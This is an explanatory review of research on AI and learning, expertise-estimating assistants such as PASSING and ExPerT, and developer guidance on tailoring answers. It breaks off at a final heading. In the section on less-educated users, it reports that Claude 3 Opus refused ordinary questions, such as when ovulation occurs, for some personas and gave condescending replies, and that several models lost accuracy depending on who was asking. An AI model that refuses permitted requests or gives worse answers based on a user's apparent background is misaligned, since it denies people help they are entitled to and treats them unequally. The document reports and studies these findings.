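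Students without AI averaged 56.3% on a test at the end of the session, and access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points. A week later, when nobody could use AI, the gain was still 5.1 points. Cheating may explain up to a third of the 6.7-point gain, because more students with AI broke the rules during the first test.

The two studies may disagree because the students in the second had a reason to learn and did not use AI to finish early. They spent as long on the task as students without AI, but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes caution that many students use AI to save time in ordinary coursework and might learn less overall.

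Using AI for explanations had a more lasting benefit than using it to do the work, though the evidence is weak. While they had AI, students who let it do the work wrote much better essays than students without it (by 0.54 standard deviations), but this advantage had vanished a week later. On the later knowledge test, students who had worked with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than students without AI, and those who had let it do the work scored 0.19 higher. Neither of these test-score differences is statistically significant by the usual threshold.

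Contractor and Reyes also compared results from 13 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for the learner. The average gain is uncertain. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) cites an analysis of studies in science and technology subjects in which the average gain disappeared after a correction for unpublished results.

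### Whether beginners lose more

When people can ask for help whenever they like, those who start out stronger often benefit more. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, AI raised test scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations among the quarter of students with the lowest grades or admission test scores, compared with up to 0.40 in the higher quarters. Weak puzzle solvers did worse when they could reveal three objects, while strong ones seem to have done better. However, these comparisons divide small samples into even smaller groups, and the chess study found no such advantage for skilled players.

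Low achievers may do better when someone else decides when they get help. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week physics experiments with 387 students in total. When students had to use the system, AI-generated hints raised low achievers' results by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers showed no significant gain and became worse at managing their own learning. When students could request help whenever they chose, high achievers improved by 0.38 standard deviations.

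One explanation is that weaker students ask too early or don't know what to ask, while stronger students can already judge when they are stuck. If so, hints at set moments would suit novices, and experts would do better with an assistant that waits for a question.

Records of competitive programmers show a similar difference over a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had links to teams in elite contests. This doesn't prove that expertise protected the elite users, because the contests ban AI and may select people who have used AI tools without neglecting their own practice.

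### When finishing the task is enough

Having an assistant do the work is sometimes worthwhile even if the user learns less. A programmer who needs Trio only once loses little by having an assistant write the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who delegated everything finished about five and a half minutes sooner than the average person without AI. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

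Delegating can take more time overall if the user later has to fix code they don't understand. In the trial, it saved five and a half minutes over two tasks. If each such error took an extra 30 minutes to fix, delegating would save time overall only when fewer than about one task in eleven led to one. The break-even rate would be lower for someone who expects to use the library often, because each task they delegate is also a missed chance to learn it.

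People may find it hard to judge how much learning they lose by relying on AI, because they see the time saved long before they see the loss. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, a drop of 18% to 24%, took about two years to appear.

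That study was not a randomized trial. It relied on students' own reports of when they started using AI, and on the assumption that their scores would otherwise have changed in the same way as those of students who hadn't started yet. Students who were already losing interest in their studies may have started using AI sooner, which would make AI's effect look larger than it was.

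## Systems that estimate a user's expertise and adjust the answer

An assistant that fits its answers to the user must first estimate how much the user knows about the question, then write an answer for someone at that level. It can mistake a novice for an expert and write a good expert-level answer that is of little use to the novice, or it can recognize a novice and still write a poor answer for that level.

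Researchers have built systems that estimate a user's expertise and adjust their answers to it. Under favorable conditions, these systems estimate expertise far better than chance, and people prefer the adjusted answers. The two main studies did not test whether those answers help people catch mistakes. Other research has found that some models answer less accurately when the user seems less educated.

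### One question at two levels

In *Clarify User Expertise*, Zhihong Cao and Chen Huang demonstrate their system, PASSING, with the question "Why can large-aperture telescopes see fainter objects?" (The aperture is the opening that lets in light.) The first answer below paraphrases the one PASSING gave to a user it had rated as an advanced beginner. The second is an invented answer for an expert.

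| User | Answer |
|---|---|
| Advanced beginner | What counts is the area of the opening, not just its width. A telescope twice as wide collects about four times as much light, so it can pick up much fainter objects. |
| Expert | Collecting area scales as D². For sky-limited point sources at fixed exposure, limiting flux scales as 1/D if seeing sets the image size and as 1/D² at the diffraction limit. |

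Both answers are correct, but the beginner's leaves out the glow of the night sky. A beginner could conclude from it that doubling a telescope's width reveals objects a quarter as bright. When the sky's light is the main obstacle and the atmosphere blurs the image, the faintest visible objects are closer to half as bright. The expert's answer covers this but explains none of its terms. Simplifying an answer can therefore remove facts along with the jargon, and a beginner is unlikely to notice the missing facts.

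Cao and Huang call for giving novices short, plain answers and experts dense answers that begin with the conclusion. But a short answer can explain too little, which was the problem for novices in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the wording of a question is weak evidence

How someone asks a question is an obvious but imperfect sign of their expertise. Novices can repeat technical terms they don't understand, and experts often ask simple questions because they are in a hurry.

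In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), students used a chatbot to research familiar and unfamiliar subjects. One accounting novice asked about "Elimination of investments in subsidiaries against equity", a phrase that also appears in the task instructions. A user who claimed expertise in computer science asked the chatbot for everything about two scheduling methods. A model given only the text rated this user as a novice because the request was so broad.

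Cao and Huang tested how consistently GPT-4o could judge expertise from a question alone. They took 50 exam questions from each of two collections and asked it five times per question to place the person asking at one of five levels or choose "unknown". It chose "unknown" 82.8% of the time for school science questions and 28.0% for harder questions from many subjects. Agreement across the five repeats was only 0.31 for the science questions and 0.41 for the harder ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

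"Unknown" was the most sensible reply, since anyone could have copied these questions from an exam, although the paper counts such replies as a weakness. Ordinary messages may contain better clues to expertise, such as what the user has already tried.

A system can also misjudge a user's expertise from earlier conversations. Cao and Huang describe an older method, IDL, that misjudged two middle-level users from their past questions. It rated the computer science user too low because their questions looked like simple quiz items, and the chemistry user too high because their questions mentioned things like EPR spectroscopy. In both cases IDL measured the difficulty of the questions, which is weak evidence of whether the user understood the answers.

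### PASSING: asking the user

PASSING tries to solve this problem by asking the user one or two questions before it answers. It sorts users into five levels from Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's 1980 account of how people acquire skills.

| Level | How a person at this level handles a problem |
|---|---|
| Novice | Knows separate facts, follows fixed rules and struggles with complex information |
| Advanced beginner | Notices some features of the situation but treats everything as equally important |
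| Competent | Makes a deliberate plan to separate what matters from what doesn't |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, but works out the response step by step |
| Expert | Sees what matters and responds intuitively |

The system chooses a level by filling in a form with five slots about the user: what they know, what kind of information they rely on, how they sort it, whether they decide by reasoning or intuition, and how personally involved they feel in the outcome.

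PASSING first drafts an answer and maps the concepts someone would need to understand it. It then chooses what to ask about and how to phrase the question. After each reply, it updates the form. It stops asking when all five slots are full or it reaches a fixed limit on questions, then picks a level and writes the final answer. It asks 1.2 questions on average.

It chooses its questions from a list of strategies that it learned through self-play, by practicing on users simulated by GPT-4o mini. For each practice question, GPT-5 mapped the necessary concepts and marked the lowest level of expertise at which someone would know each one. A simulated novice could use only the novice-level concepts, while a simulated expert could use all of them.

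In the first stage of practice, a model reviewed the conversations, found which questions had revealed the most, and turned the lessons into general advice about what to ask. In the second stage, the simulated users had different personalities and could refuse to answer, so PASSING had to learn to phrase its questions in ways that people would tolerate. Cao and Huang ended up with 13 strategies for what to ask and eight for how to ask it. One is to ask how a concept differs from a similar one. Another is to acknowledge that a subject is difficult, then ask about one simple part of it.

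In the telescope example, PASSING first asked whether the user knew what light-gathering power meant and how it differed from magnification. The user had thought a bigger aperture mainly helped with zooming in. PASSING then asked how the user would collect more rainwater, and how that might relate to a telescope. The user guessed that a wider opening would catch more rain, and so perhaps more light.

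That was enough to fill all five slots, but some entries are doubtful. PASSING recorded the user's way of deciding as "intuitive", which in the Dreyfus model indicates an expert, although the user was plainly guessing. It also recorded the user as emotionally detached from two short replies about telescopes. The rating of advanced beginner still seems reasonable. The rainwater question probably helped the user more than it improved the estimate, because it gave away most of the answer.

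### How accurate PASSING's estimates were

Cao and Huang tested PASSING with new simulated users and with ten graduate students. The table shows how often it chose the right one of five levels.

| Model and questions | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harder questions from many subjects | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, school science questions | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, harder questions from many subjects | 77.1% | 67.3% |
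| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, school science questions | 78.9% | 56.0% |

The comparison methods scored between 16% and 22%, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers assigned each user a level regardless of how the question was worded, so methods that didn't ask the user anything had almost no evidence of that level. The comparison shows that asking helps when the wording contains no clues, but not how much it would help with ordinary messages.

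The learned strategies may also matter less than asking questions. When Cao and Huang removed one of the two lists, accuracy with simulated users was still at least 65.7%, and in two of the eight comparisons it did not fall. They did not test a version that asked questions without either list.

The numbers for the harder questions are also inconsistent. The 77.1% corresponds to 54 correct estimates out of 70, but the paper describes a test set of 50 of these questions and a practice set of 70. If the test included practice questions, the result may be too high.

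The results with people have a bigger weakness, because the graduate students were acting out levels of expertise. Each student played all five, ten conversations at a time, using the same level descriptions as the simulated users, sample replies, and a list of concepts they were supposed to know. Computer scientists pretending not to understand telescopes may be more consistent in their ignorance than real beginners, who might be confidently wrong or give a correct answer for a bad reason. PASSING's accuracy with real novices and experts is therefore unknown.

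Asking users about their knowledge could also make them accept more of the flawed answers that follow, because the questions may suggest that the assistant has taken care over the reply. Two questions about preferences had this effect in Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks. The students were more satisfied with PASSING than with IDL, by more than one point on a five-point scale, but their ratings can't show whether the questions had this effect.

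### ExPerT: wording and typing rhythm

Park and colleagues designed ExPerT to estimate expertise without interrupting the user. It combines the text of a question with a record of how the user typed it, on the theory that people type familiar terms faster and more evenly than unfamiliar ones. For each word, the system calculates how long the user held down the keys, how long they paused between keystrokes, how fast they typed and how many times they pressed backspace.

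In one study, 40 university students with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business spent 25 minutes on a task in each of the three subjects, so everyone worked partly outside their own field. Before sending each question, students rated their own knowledge of its topic on a five-level scale from novice to expert, which produced 1,270 questions with self-ratings. Their ratings often changed during a task, rising as they learned more and falling when they met something unexpected, which supports estimating expertise again for each question.

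GPT-4.1, an older model, then estimated the level for each question. It first estimated the student's usual level from ten of their other questions, along with typing data and self-ratings. It could normally adjust that level up or down by one for the current question. Requests for definitions and hesitation over technical terms usually lowered the estimate. Fluent typing alone could not raise it, because a fast typist may know nothing about chemistry.

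The table shows the average distance between the estimates and the students' self-ratings. The second row is calculated from the number of questions at each level.

| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| IDL, the best of the earlier methods tested | 1.162 |
| Calling every user a novice | 0.947 |
| Typing rhythm only | 0.790 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| Text and typing rhythm (ExPerT) | 0.398 |

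Park and colleagues emphasize that ExPerT's error was 65.7% lower than IDL's. But students called themselves novices for 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a system that always answered "novice" would also have beaten IDL. The text-only version is a fairer comparison because it was also given ten labeled examples from the same student. Adding typing data reduced its error by about 18%.

Much of ExPerT's accuracy may come from those examples. If a student has given ten self-ratings, the most common one might be a good guess for the eleventh, but the researchers did not compare ExPerT with this method. ExPerT did worse when the examples came from other people, because typing habits vary so much. A new user would therefore have to rate several questions before the system worked well.

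The system was also much better at recognizing novices than experts. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts. The expert score is uncertain because only 45 questions came from self-described experts.

Self-ratings are an imperfect standard, but here they were somewhat related to knowledge. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, students who had rated themselves novices in chemistry averaged 5.1, and those who had rated themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3.

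### What the typing data costs

A typing record can reveal who someone is as well as what they know. In a separate exercise, Park and colleagues had each student type the same paragraph and found clear differences in rhythm between individuals. They acknowledge that a typing record could identify a person and suggest processing it on the user's own device. The record also includes text that the user deleted and so did not choose to share. For example, someone might type "my husband hits me", then delete it and ask about divorce law instead.

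Typing is also an unreliable clue to expertise for many users. A motor impairment, tiredness or an unfamiliar keyboard can make an expert hesitate. The researchers prevented students from copying and pasting, but in ordinary use a novice can paste a technical question instead of typing it, and a person who dictates leaves no keystrokes.

Estimating expertise from typing data seems to have little benefit over asking people their level. In the main study, students saw two answers to each question, one ordinary and one adjusted to their self-rated level, without knowing which was which. They rated their satisfaction with the ordinary answers at an average of 3.71 out of 5 and with the adjusted answers at 4.36, although the adjustment used no typing data.

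Park and colleagues tested ExPerT's own estimates in a follow-up with 16 of the students and a newer model, GPT-5.3. Students rated ordinary answers 3.59, answers based on ExPerT's estimates 3.98 and answers based on self-ratings 4.01. A menu for rating their own knowledge of the topic would therefore have satisfied them just as well as a system that recorded every keystroke. ExPerT saves users from filling in that menu each time, but it learns from their earlier self-ratings and would reproduce any errors in them, so a novice who overestimates their knowledge could make both methods inaccurate.

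We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from matching answers to the user's level. The ordinary answers were written without added style instructions, and an instruction to write clearly for a particular kind of reader might improve an answer even if it names the wrong kind. To find out, researchers would have to give some people answers written for a level that isn't theirs, which neither study did deliberately.

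### Whether adjusted answers help people catch errors

PASSING and ExPerT both produced answers that people liked, but neither study measured how often users accepted wrong answers. One of ExPerT's examples shows why satisfaction is a poor substitute for that measurement. A novice asked for an explanation of molecular symmetry simple enough for a child. The adjusted answer defines symmetry as having two halves that look the same, then says that the bent shape of a water molecule "slightly breaks the symmetry". But a water molecule is symmetric by that definition, because its two halves match, with a hydrogen atom on each side of the oxygen.

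The ordinary answer to this question contained a similar mistake, so adjusting the answer did not cause the mistake, but it did not remove it either. Park and colleagues present the example as a success because the explanation builds up the idea in small steps. A reader who finds those steps easy to follow has no obvious reason to doubt the last step.

ExPerT's instructions to the model do little to prevent this. ExPerT tells the model to give novices simple, concrete explanations. Only the expert profile lists accuracy as a quality of a good answer, and none of the profiles includes an instruction to provide sources or say how certain the model is. A system could easily add such instructions. It could give novices one source that is simple enough to check, and tell experts which assumption the answer depends on.

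Cao and Huang used GPT-5 to judge the accuracy of PASSING's answers. The scores were mostly similar to those for the other methods. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the harder questions, however, PASSING scored 4.08 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for IDL and 4.26 for a plain request for an estimate. They did not report accuracy separately for each level, so a drop in accuracy for novices could have gone unnoticed.

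Unlike those two studies, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how often people end up with the right answer when a chatbot gives them a wrong one. People who trusted chatbots more did worse, and people who knew more about chatbots did better. Greater familiarity with the subject was also associated with fewer right answers. This is only a correlation, and results varied a great deal from question to question. But if familiarity with a subject often has this effect, a system that gives briefer answers to people who seem to know the subject could remove detail they need.

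To test directly how adjusting answers affects reliance, researchers could plant errors in some of the answers at each level of expertise, then randomly give participants an answer suited to their level, one suited to a different level, or an unadjusted one. They could then count how many right and wrong answers people accepted. They would also need to measure participants' knowledge, since role-play and self-ratings can't show which mistakes a real novice would miss.

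### Guessing too low and guessing too high

A system's average accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to rate users too low or too high. In 330 estimates of simulated users, across both models and both sets of questions, PASSING rated the user too low 52 times and too high 12 times. With GPT-4o, it recognized 32 of 33 novices but only 12 of 33 experts. It rated most of the other experts as proficient, so their answers may not have been very different from those written for experts.

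When an assistant overestimates a novice's expertise, its answer may leave terms undefined and skip steps. The novice might ask for a simpler version, but might also accept the answer without understanding it or fail to notice that a step is missing. When the assistant underestimates an expert, the expert may have to read through familiar material or ask again. Palta and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with replies pitched below their level. But experts can usually tell when an answer is too basic for them, so this mistake is easier to correct.

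Suppose that an answer pitched too high costs a novice ten minutes on average, and one pitched too low costs an expert one minute. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance that the user is an expert, the assistant should give the expert version only when

(1 − p) × 10 < p × 1

which means that p must be above about 91%. At 80%, giving the expert version would cost two minutes on average and the novice version less than one, even though the user is probably an expert. An assistant that is unsure should therefore lean toward the fuller explanation, as long as errors for novices really are that much more expensive. PASSING's caution is useful by this standard. Of the 37 simulated users it rated as experts, 35 were experts and the other two were proficient.

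Mistaking an expert for a novice would do far more harm than wasting a minute of their time if answers for novices left out something important. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug may need a number, but a system that takes the nurse for a patient might only advise seeing a doctor. The harm would also be greater if the model gave less accurate answers to apparent novices.

An estimate of a user's expertise that is too high or too low lasts longer when the user can't see it. Park and colleagues told the model never to mention the user's expertise, so that students couldn't tell which answer was adjusted. That makes sense in an experiment, but in a product it would keep people from correcting a wrong estimate. An assistant could instead begin with a phrase such as "Assuming you haven't studied optics", which shows the user what to correct.

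### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer less accurately when the user appears less educated. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, and put a short description of the person asking before some of them. In one experiment, paired descriptions gave the same hobbies and used similar language but differed in level of education. The table shows the share of science exam questions each model answered correctly.

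| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

The effect varied widely between models. Claude scored 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but only 2.4 points lower for the less educated American. GPT-4's score hardly changed with these descriptions, although with another set it fell two to three points when the user was less educated. Llama scored lower with any description than with none, and lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Some models evidently lose accuracy when they receive any irrelevant personal details.

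Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Across several experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the user wasn't described and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It refused to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question correctly for others. In another refusal, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

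Many of the user descriptions were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge. One user, Alexei from a small Russian village, introduced himself in broken English and talked about fishing and old cars. Some of Claude's replies were also in broken English, as if it were playing the character described. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, so these results may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use.

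Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Models may pick up prejudices from their training text. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer ones that confirm what they already believe, which could teach models to tell less knowledgeable users what those users expect to hear. The study did not test either explanation. The researchers also warn that features like ChatGPT's memory, which carries personal details from one conversation to the next, could spread the effect to questions where those details are irrelevant.

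All three models are now far behind the best. Readers could easily miss this, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026, and MIT News' *Study* described the three as "leading AI models" in February 2026.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered the same factual question from different people. For example, a high school student, a graduate student and a medical historian might each ask where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. The researchers found that details about the person could make models less accurate. They argue that a model may change its phrasing to suit the person, but the facts should stay the same.

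*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang et al., 2026) placed health questions and safety tests at the end of simulated conversations that gave clues about the user's education, first language, health insurance and manner of speaking. It also planted false statements in the conversations, and did the same with math problems. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 models. Performance fell considerably on three of the four question sets, but that result combines the false statements with the clues about users, so it doesn't show how much education matters.

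For the simulated conversations, Kondrup and colleagues measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Some of these would have changed anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. They also found that some wrong answers became right. Newer models therefore still seem sensitive to who is asking, but this may not consistently hurt people with less education.

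Users can get worse answers even if a system never estimates their education. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Its answers were more often wrong when the questions were in African American, Indian or Singaporean English than when they were in standard American English. Typing errors made this worse. The researchers think that training Rufus on common grammatical patterns, such as leaving out "is", could greatly improve its answers to some of these users. Rufus needs to understand these questions better, and estimating the user's expertise would not help with that.

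Weaker models may also lack the skill to write for a lower level. *EduAdapt* (2025) examined 60 answers that three small open models wrote for schoolchildren of different ages. Some answers for the youngest children used suitably simple language but contained frequent fabrications. The models also made factual errors in answers for older pupils, so simplifying may not have caused the fabrications.

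These findings matter for systems like ExPerT because such systems explicitly identify novice users to the model. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may remain accurate when given that label. A developer can check this with a simple test: ask a model the same factual questions with each expertise level attached and with none, repeating each several times to allow for random variation. If the answers given with the novice label contain more errors, the system should determine the facts first and then adjust only the explanation.

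## What developers tell their assistants to do, and the arguments over adjusting

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how they want their models to behave. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave that way.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec has become less specific about length. The first version, from 2024, listed default behaviors that included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", asking clarifying questions when necessary and expressing uncertainty. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. The company has removed most of its detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes,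 reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of default. The assistant can change its tone and style without a direct request, but it can depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. An earlier version of the spec, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists clues that can change the flexible defaults, such as context, background knowledge and the user's history. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for swearing. OpenAI made as many rules as possible flexible in this way to avoid being paternalistic. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found that the two kinds of default still work the same way.

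An assistant that follows these rules may give short answers to someone who writes short messages, even if that person never asked for them, but it must not mislead that person. Caveats are hard to classify because some are only a matter of style, while others are part of a true answer. The assistant can usually leave out "everyone is different," but not "this deletes the file permanently."

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in cases they hadn't foreseen, but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from them. GPT should therefore point out consequences the user may have missed, such as the likely regret after an angry email, and leave the choice to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model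 how to handle hard cases. A beginner who asks for a bare answer to a risky question is one of those hard cases.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a rule from October 2025 against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither users nor developers can override it. Two changes from August 2026 are more relevant to wrong answers. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. One of the five values in the October version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

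OpenAI has rules for adjusting answers to the user's age. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces principles for users aged 13 to 17. Age is a poor guide to expertise, since a 16-year-old may know far more about programming than their parents.

### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "principles and rules of action" with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn programming. It also lists needless caveats and lecturing among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

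This test works well when the harm from relying on AI is lost learning, because people can decide whether they care about that. It works less well for wrong answers, because a novice who can't see an error may still endorse the answer after careful reflection.

Microsoft wrote its guide on checkable evidence for product designers, not as instructions for a model.

### Who has to change the setting

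Developers also let people change how an assistant answers. The controls differ in what they change and in who has to know about them.

| Control | What it changes | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The model's default style | Length, tone and pacing for everyone who uses that model | The developer |
| Verbosity setting, which OpenAI added for app makers with GPT-5 | Length of answers in another company's app | The company that builds the app |
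| ChatGPT's Personalization menu | Base style and tone, warmth, use of emoji | The user |
| Custom instructions | Anything the user asks for in advance, such as definitions of technical terms | The user |
| Study or learning modes | More questions and hints, fewer direct answers | The user or a teacher |
| Memory | Which details carry over from earlier conversations | The model uses them automatically, but the user must notice and correct mistakes |
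| OpenAI's healthcare configurations | Can add a search of medical evidence, with citations | The company that builds the app |

To benefit from custom instructions, a novice has to realize that the usual answers leave something out, know that the setting exists and know what to ask for. Experts are more likely to do each of these. Most novices will therefore get the default the developer or app maker has chosen.

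OpenAI has been making that default shorter. Its release notes for 2026 describe updates that put the most important information first, cut unnecessary caveats and produced fewer overly long answers. On the day the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for ChatGPT users who were on the Free and Go plans or not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change.

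People who use ChatGPT without an account probably include many beginners, so this change may affect novices more than experts. It won't necessarily harm them, and less flattery may even make people less likely to trust a bad answer. But a model pushed to be brief may also leave out warnings or corrections, as some older models did when told to give short answers. Changes to length can have other side effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of answers, after less than a week in use, because automated monitoring had flagged more of the model's content.

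### One answer for everyone

The simplest design gives everyone the same answer to the same question. The assistant doesn't have to guess who is asking, so it can't mistake a novice for an expert or give less accurate information to someone who seems uneducated. People can compare answers, and developers have only one version of each answer to test for errors.

No single answer length suits everyone. Suppose a full answer contains 200 words that an expert doesn't need. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes 50 seconds, or about 17 minutes a day for an expert who reads 20 such answers. Skimming would take less time, but the expert may then miss the one sentence that was new.

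Defenders of a uniform answer can reply that experts are more likely to know how to ask for less, so if the default has to inconvenience somebody, it should be them. This is a good argument for writing the default with novices in mind, but it gets weaker as the default gets longer, because a novice with a simple question doesn't want 200 extra words either.

### Silent adjustment

People adjust to each other without announcing it. A doctor explains a scan differently to a colleague than to a patient, and would sound rude if they told the patient "you seem not to know much about this". An assistant that adjusts silently also saves the user from answering questions.

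OpenAI's current rules favor this approach for what a model remembers. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should use context and history to adapt, without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a privacy example in which a user tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, then asks it in another to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy in that message.

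Adjusting answers without telling the user is less welcome if it hides something from them. Two people could ask about the same medicine and get different warnings without knowing it. Users may also not want a company to keep a record of what they don't know.

Adjusting only the explanation, and never the facts or warnings, would answer part of this objection. OpenAI's reasoning is consistent with this approach, since the company wants a model to change its factual stance only on explicit request, so that users can see the change. The assistant's estimate of the user's expertise would still be invisible, but the user could ask to see it, correct it or switch it off without revealing it to colleagues.

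### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask the user questions. This keeps the user in control, and the assistant may learn things it could not infer from the user's wording. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a person's full situation or what they will do with an answer.

But people who want a quick answer dislike being questioned, and "Are you a beginner?" can sound condescending. Novices may also misjudge their own level. Zheng and colleagues found that questions can even make people accept flawed answers more often. And when software sends the request automatically, there may be nobody to reply.

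Most of these problems are smaller if the assistant asks about the situation instead of the person. "Is this for an adult or a child?" is easy to answer and insults nobody, and the correct dose depends on the answer. The assistant should ask only when the answer would significantly change its response. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous request if it can, and adding "if it's for a child, the limit is lower" may be quicker than asking.

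### A layered answer

A layered answer gives the result first and puts the reasons and checks separately, such as behind a link or in a second section. Readers can stop at the result or read on, depending on how much they know, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate anyone's expertise or ignore a request for brevity.

But many people never take the next step, as Kim and colleagues found with source links. Novices are also the least likely to know that the hidden part contains something they need.

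The first layer therefore has to include anything the user can't safely miss. A specific label for the next layer, such as "Check whether your other tablets contain the same drug", would also help because it gives the reader a reason to continue that "more details" doesn't. But a cautious company could decide that every warning is essential and move them all to the top, making the answer long again, so it needs a rule for deciding which warnings belong there.

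### A short request with permanent consequences

Suppose someone writes that Git won't update their project because of "local changes", and asks for a command to fix it but no explanation. Git, a program that records versions of files, has blocked the update because it would overwrite edits the user hasn't yet saved to that record. The request suggests a novice, since most experienced programmers know how to deal with this message.

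One common fix is `git reset --hard`, which erases those edits. Another is `git stash`, which sets them aside so the user can restore them later. After either one, `git pull` will download the new version.

| Design | Possible answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One terse answer for everyone | `git reset --hard`, then `git pull` | The user loses work without knowing that the command would delete it |
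| Silent adjustment | The first fix for an apparent expert, the second with an explanation for an apparent novice | A short, confident request may look like an expert's |
| Asking the user | "Do you want to keep your edits?" | The user may not know which edits Git means |
| Layered answer | `git stash`, then `git pull`. "Your edits are saved. `git stash pop` brings them back." Details one step away | Restoring the edits may cause a conflict that the user doesn't know how to resolve |

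The safe answer is almost as short as the dangerous one, so the user's wish for brevity doesn't justify the dangerous one. If the user wants to discard the edits, the assistant can give the first command and add "this permanently deletes your unsaved edits". That warning describes what the command will do, which isn't the kind of explanation the user declined.

The warning places little burden on experts. If it takes two seconds to read and losing the edits would mean redoing three hours of work, it is worth including as long as it saves at least one reader in 5,400. This assumes that people read the warning. If the assistant attached one to every harmless command, users would soon stop reading them, so the same reasoning supports dropping trivial warnings. And if the user has already written "I know this deletes my edits", repeating it would be condescending.

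More is at stake when an assistant runs the command itself. In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule that agents should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. In October 2026, it moved this rule to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports that Claude Opus told him it would make little practical difference. An expert who waives the rule probably knows what could go wrong, but a novice might waive it just to stop the agent from asking questions.

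If someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine and wants only a number, the right number may depend on the person's age, the product and what else they are taking. The answer can be one line long, but it should say whom the number is for and mention the most dangerous exception.

In both cases, an assistant should keep any information that would change what the user does next and that they would otherwise discover too late. That includes permanent consequences, a false belief behind the question and any assumption that, if wrong, would make the answer dangerous. If the man who took bromide did read advice meant for cleaning, the assistant should have told him that bromide was not for eating. Background such as the chemistry of bromide or the history of Git can wait until the user asks.

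### The call to measure over-reliance

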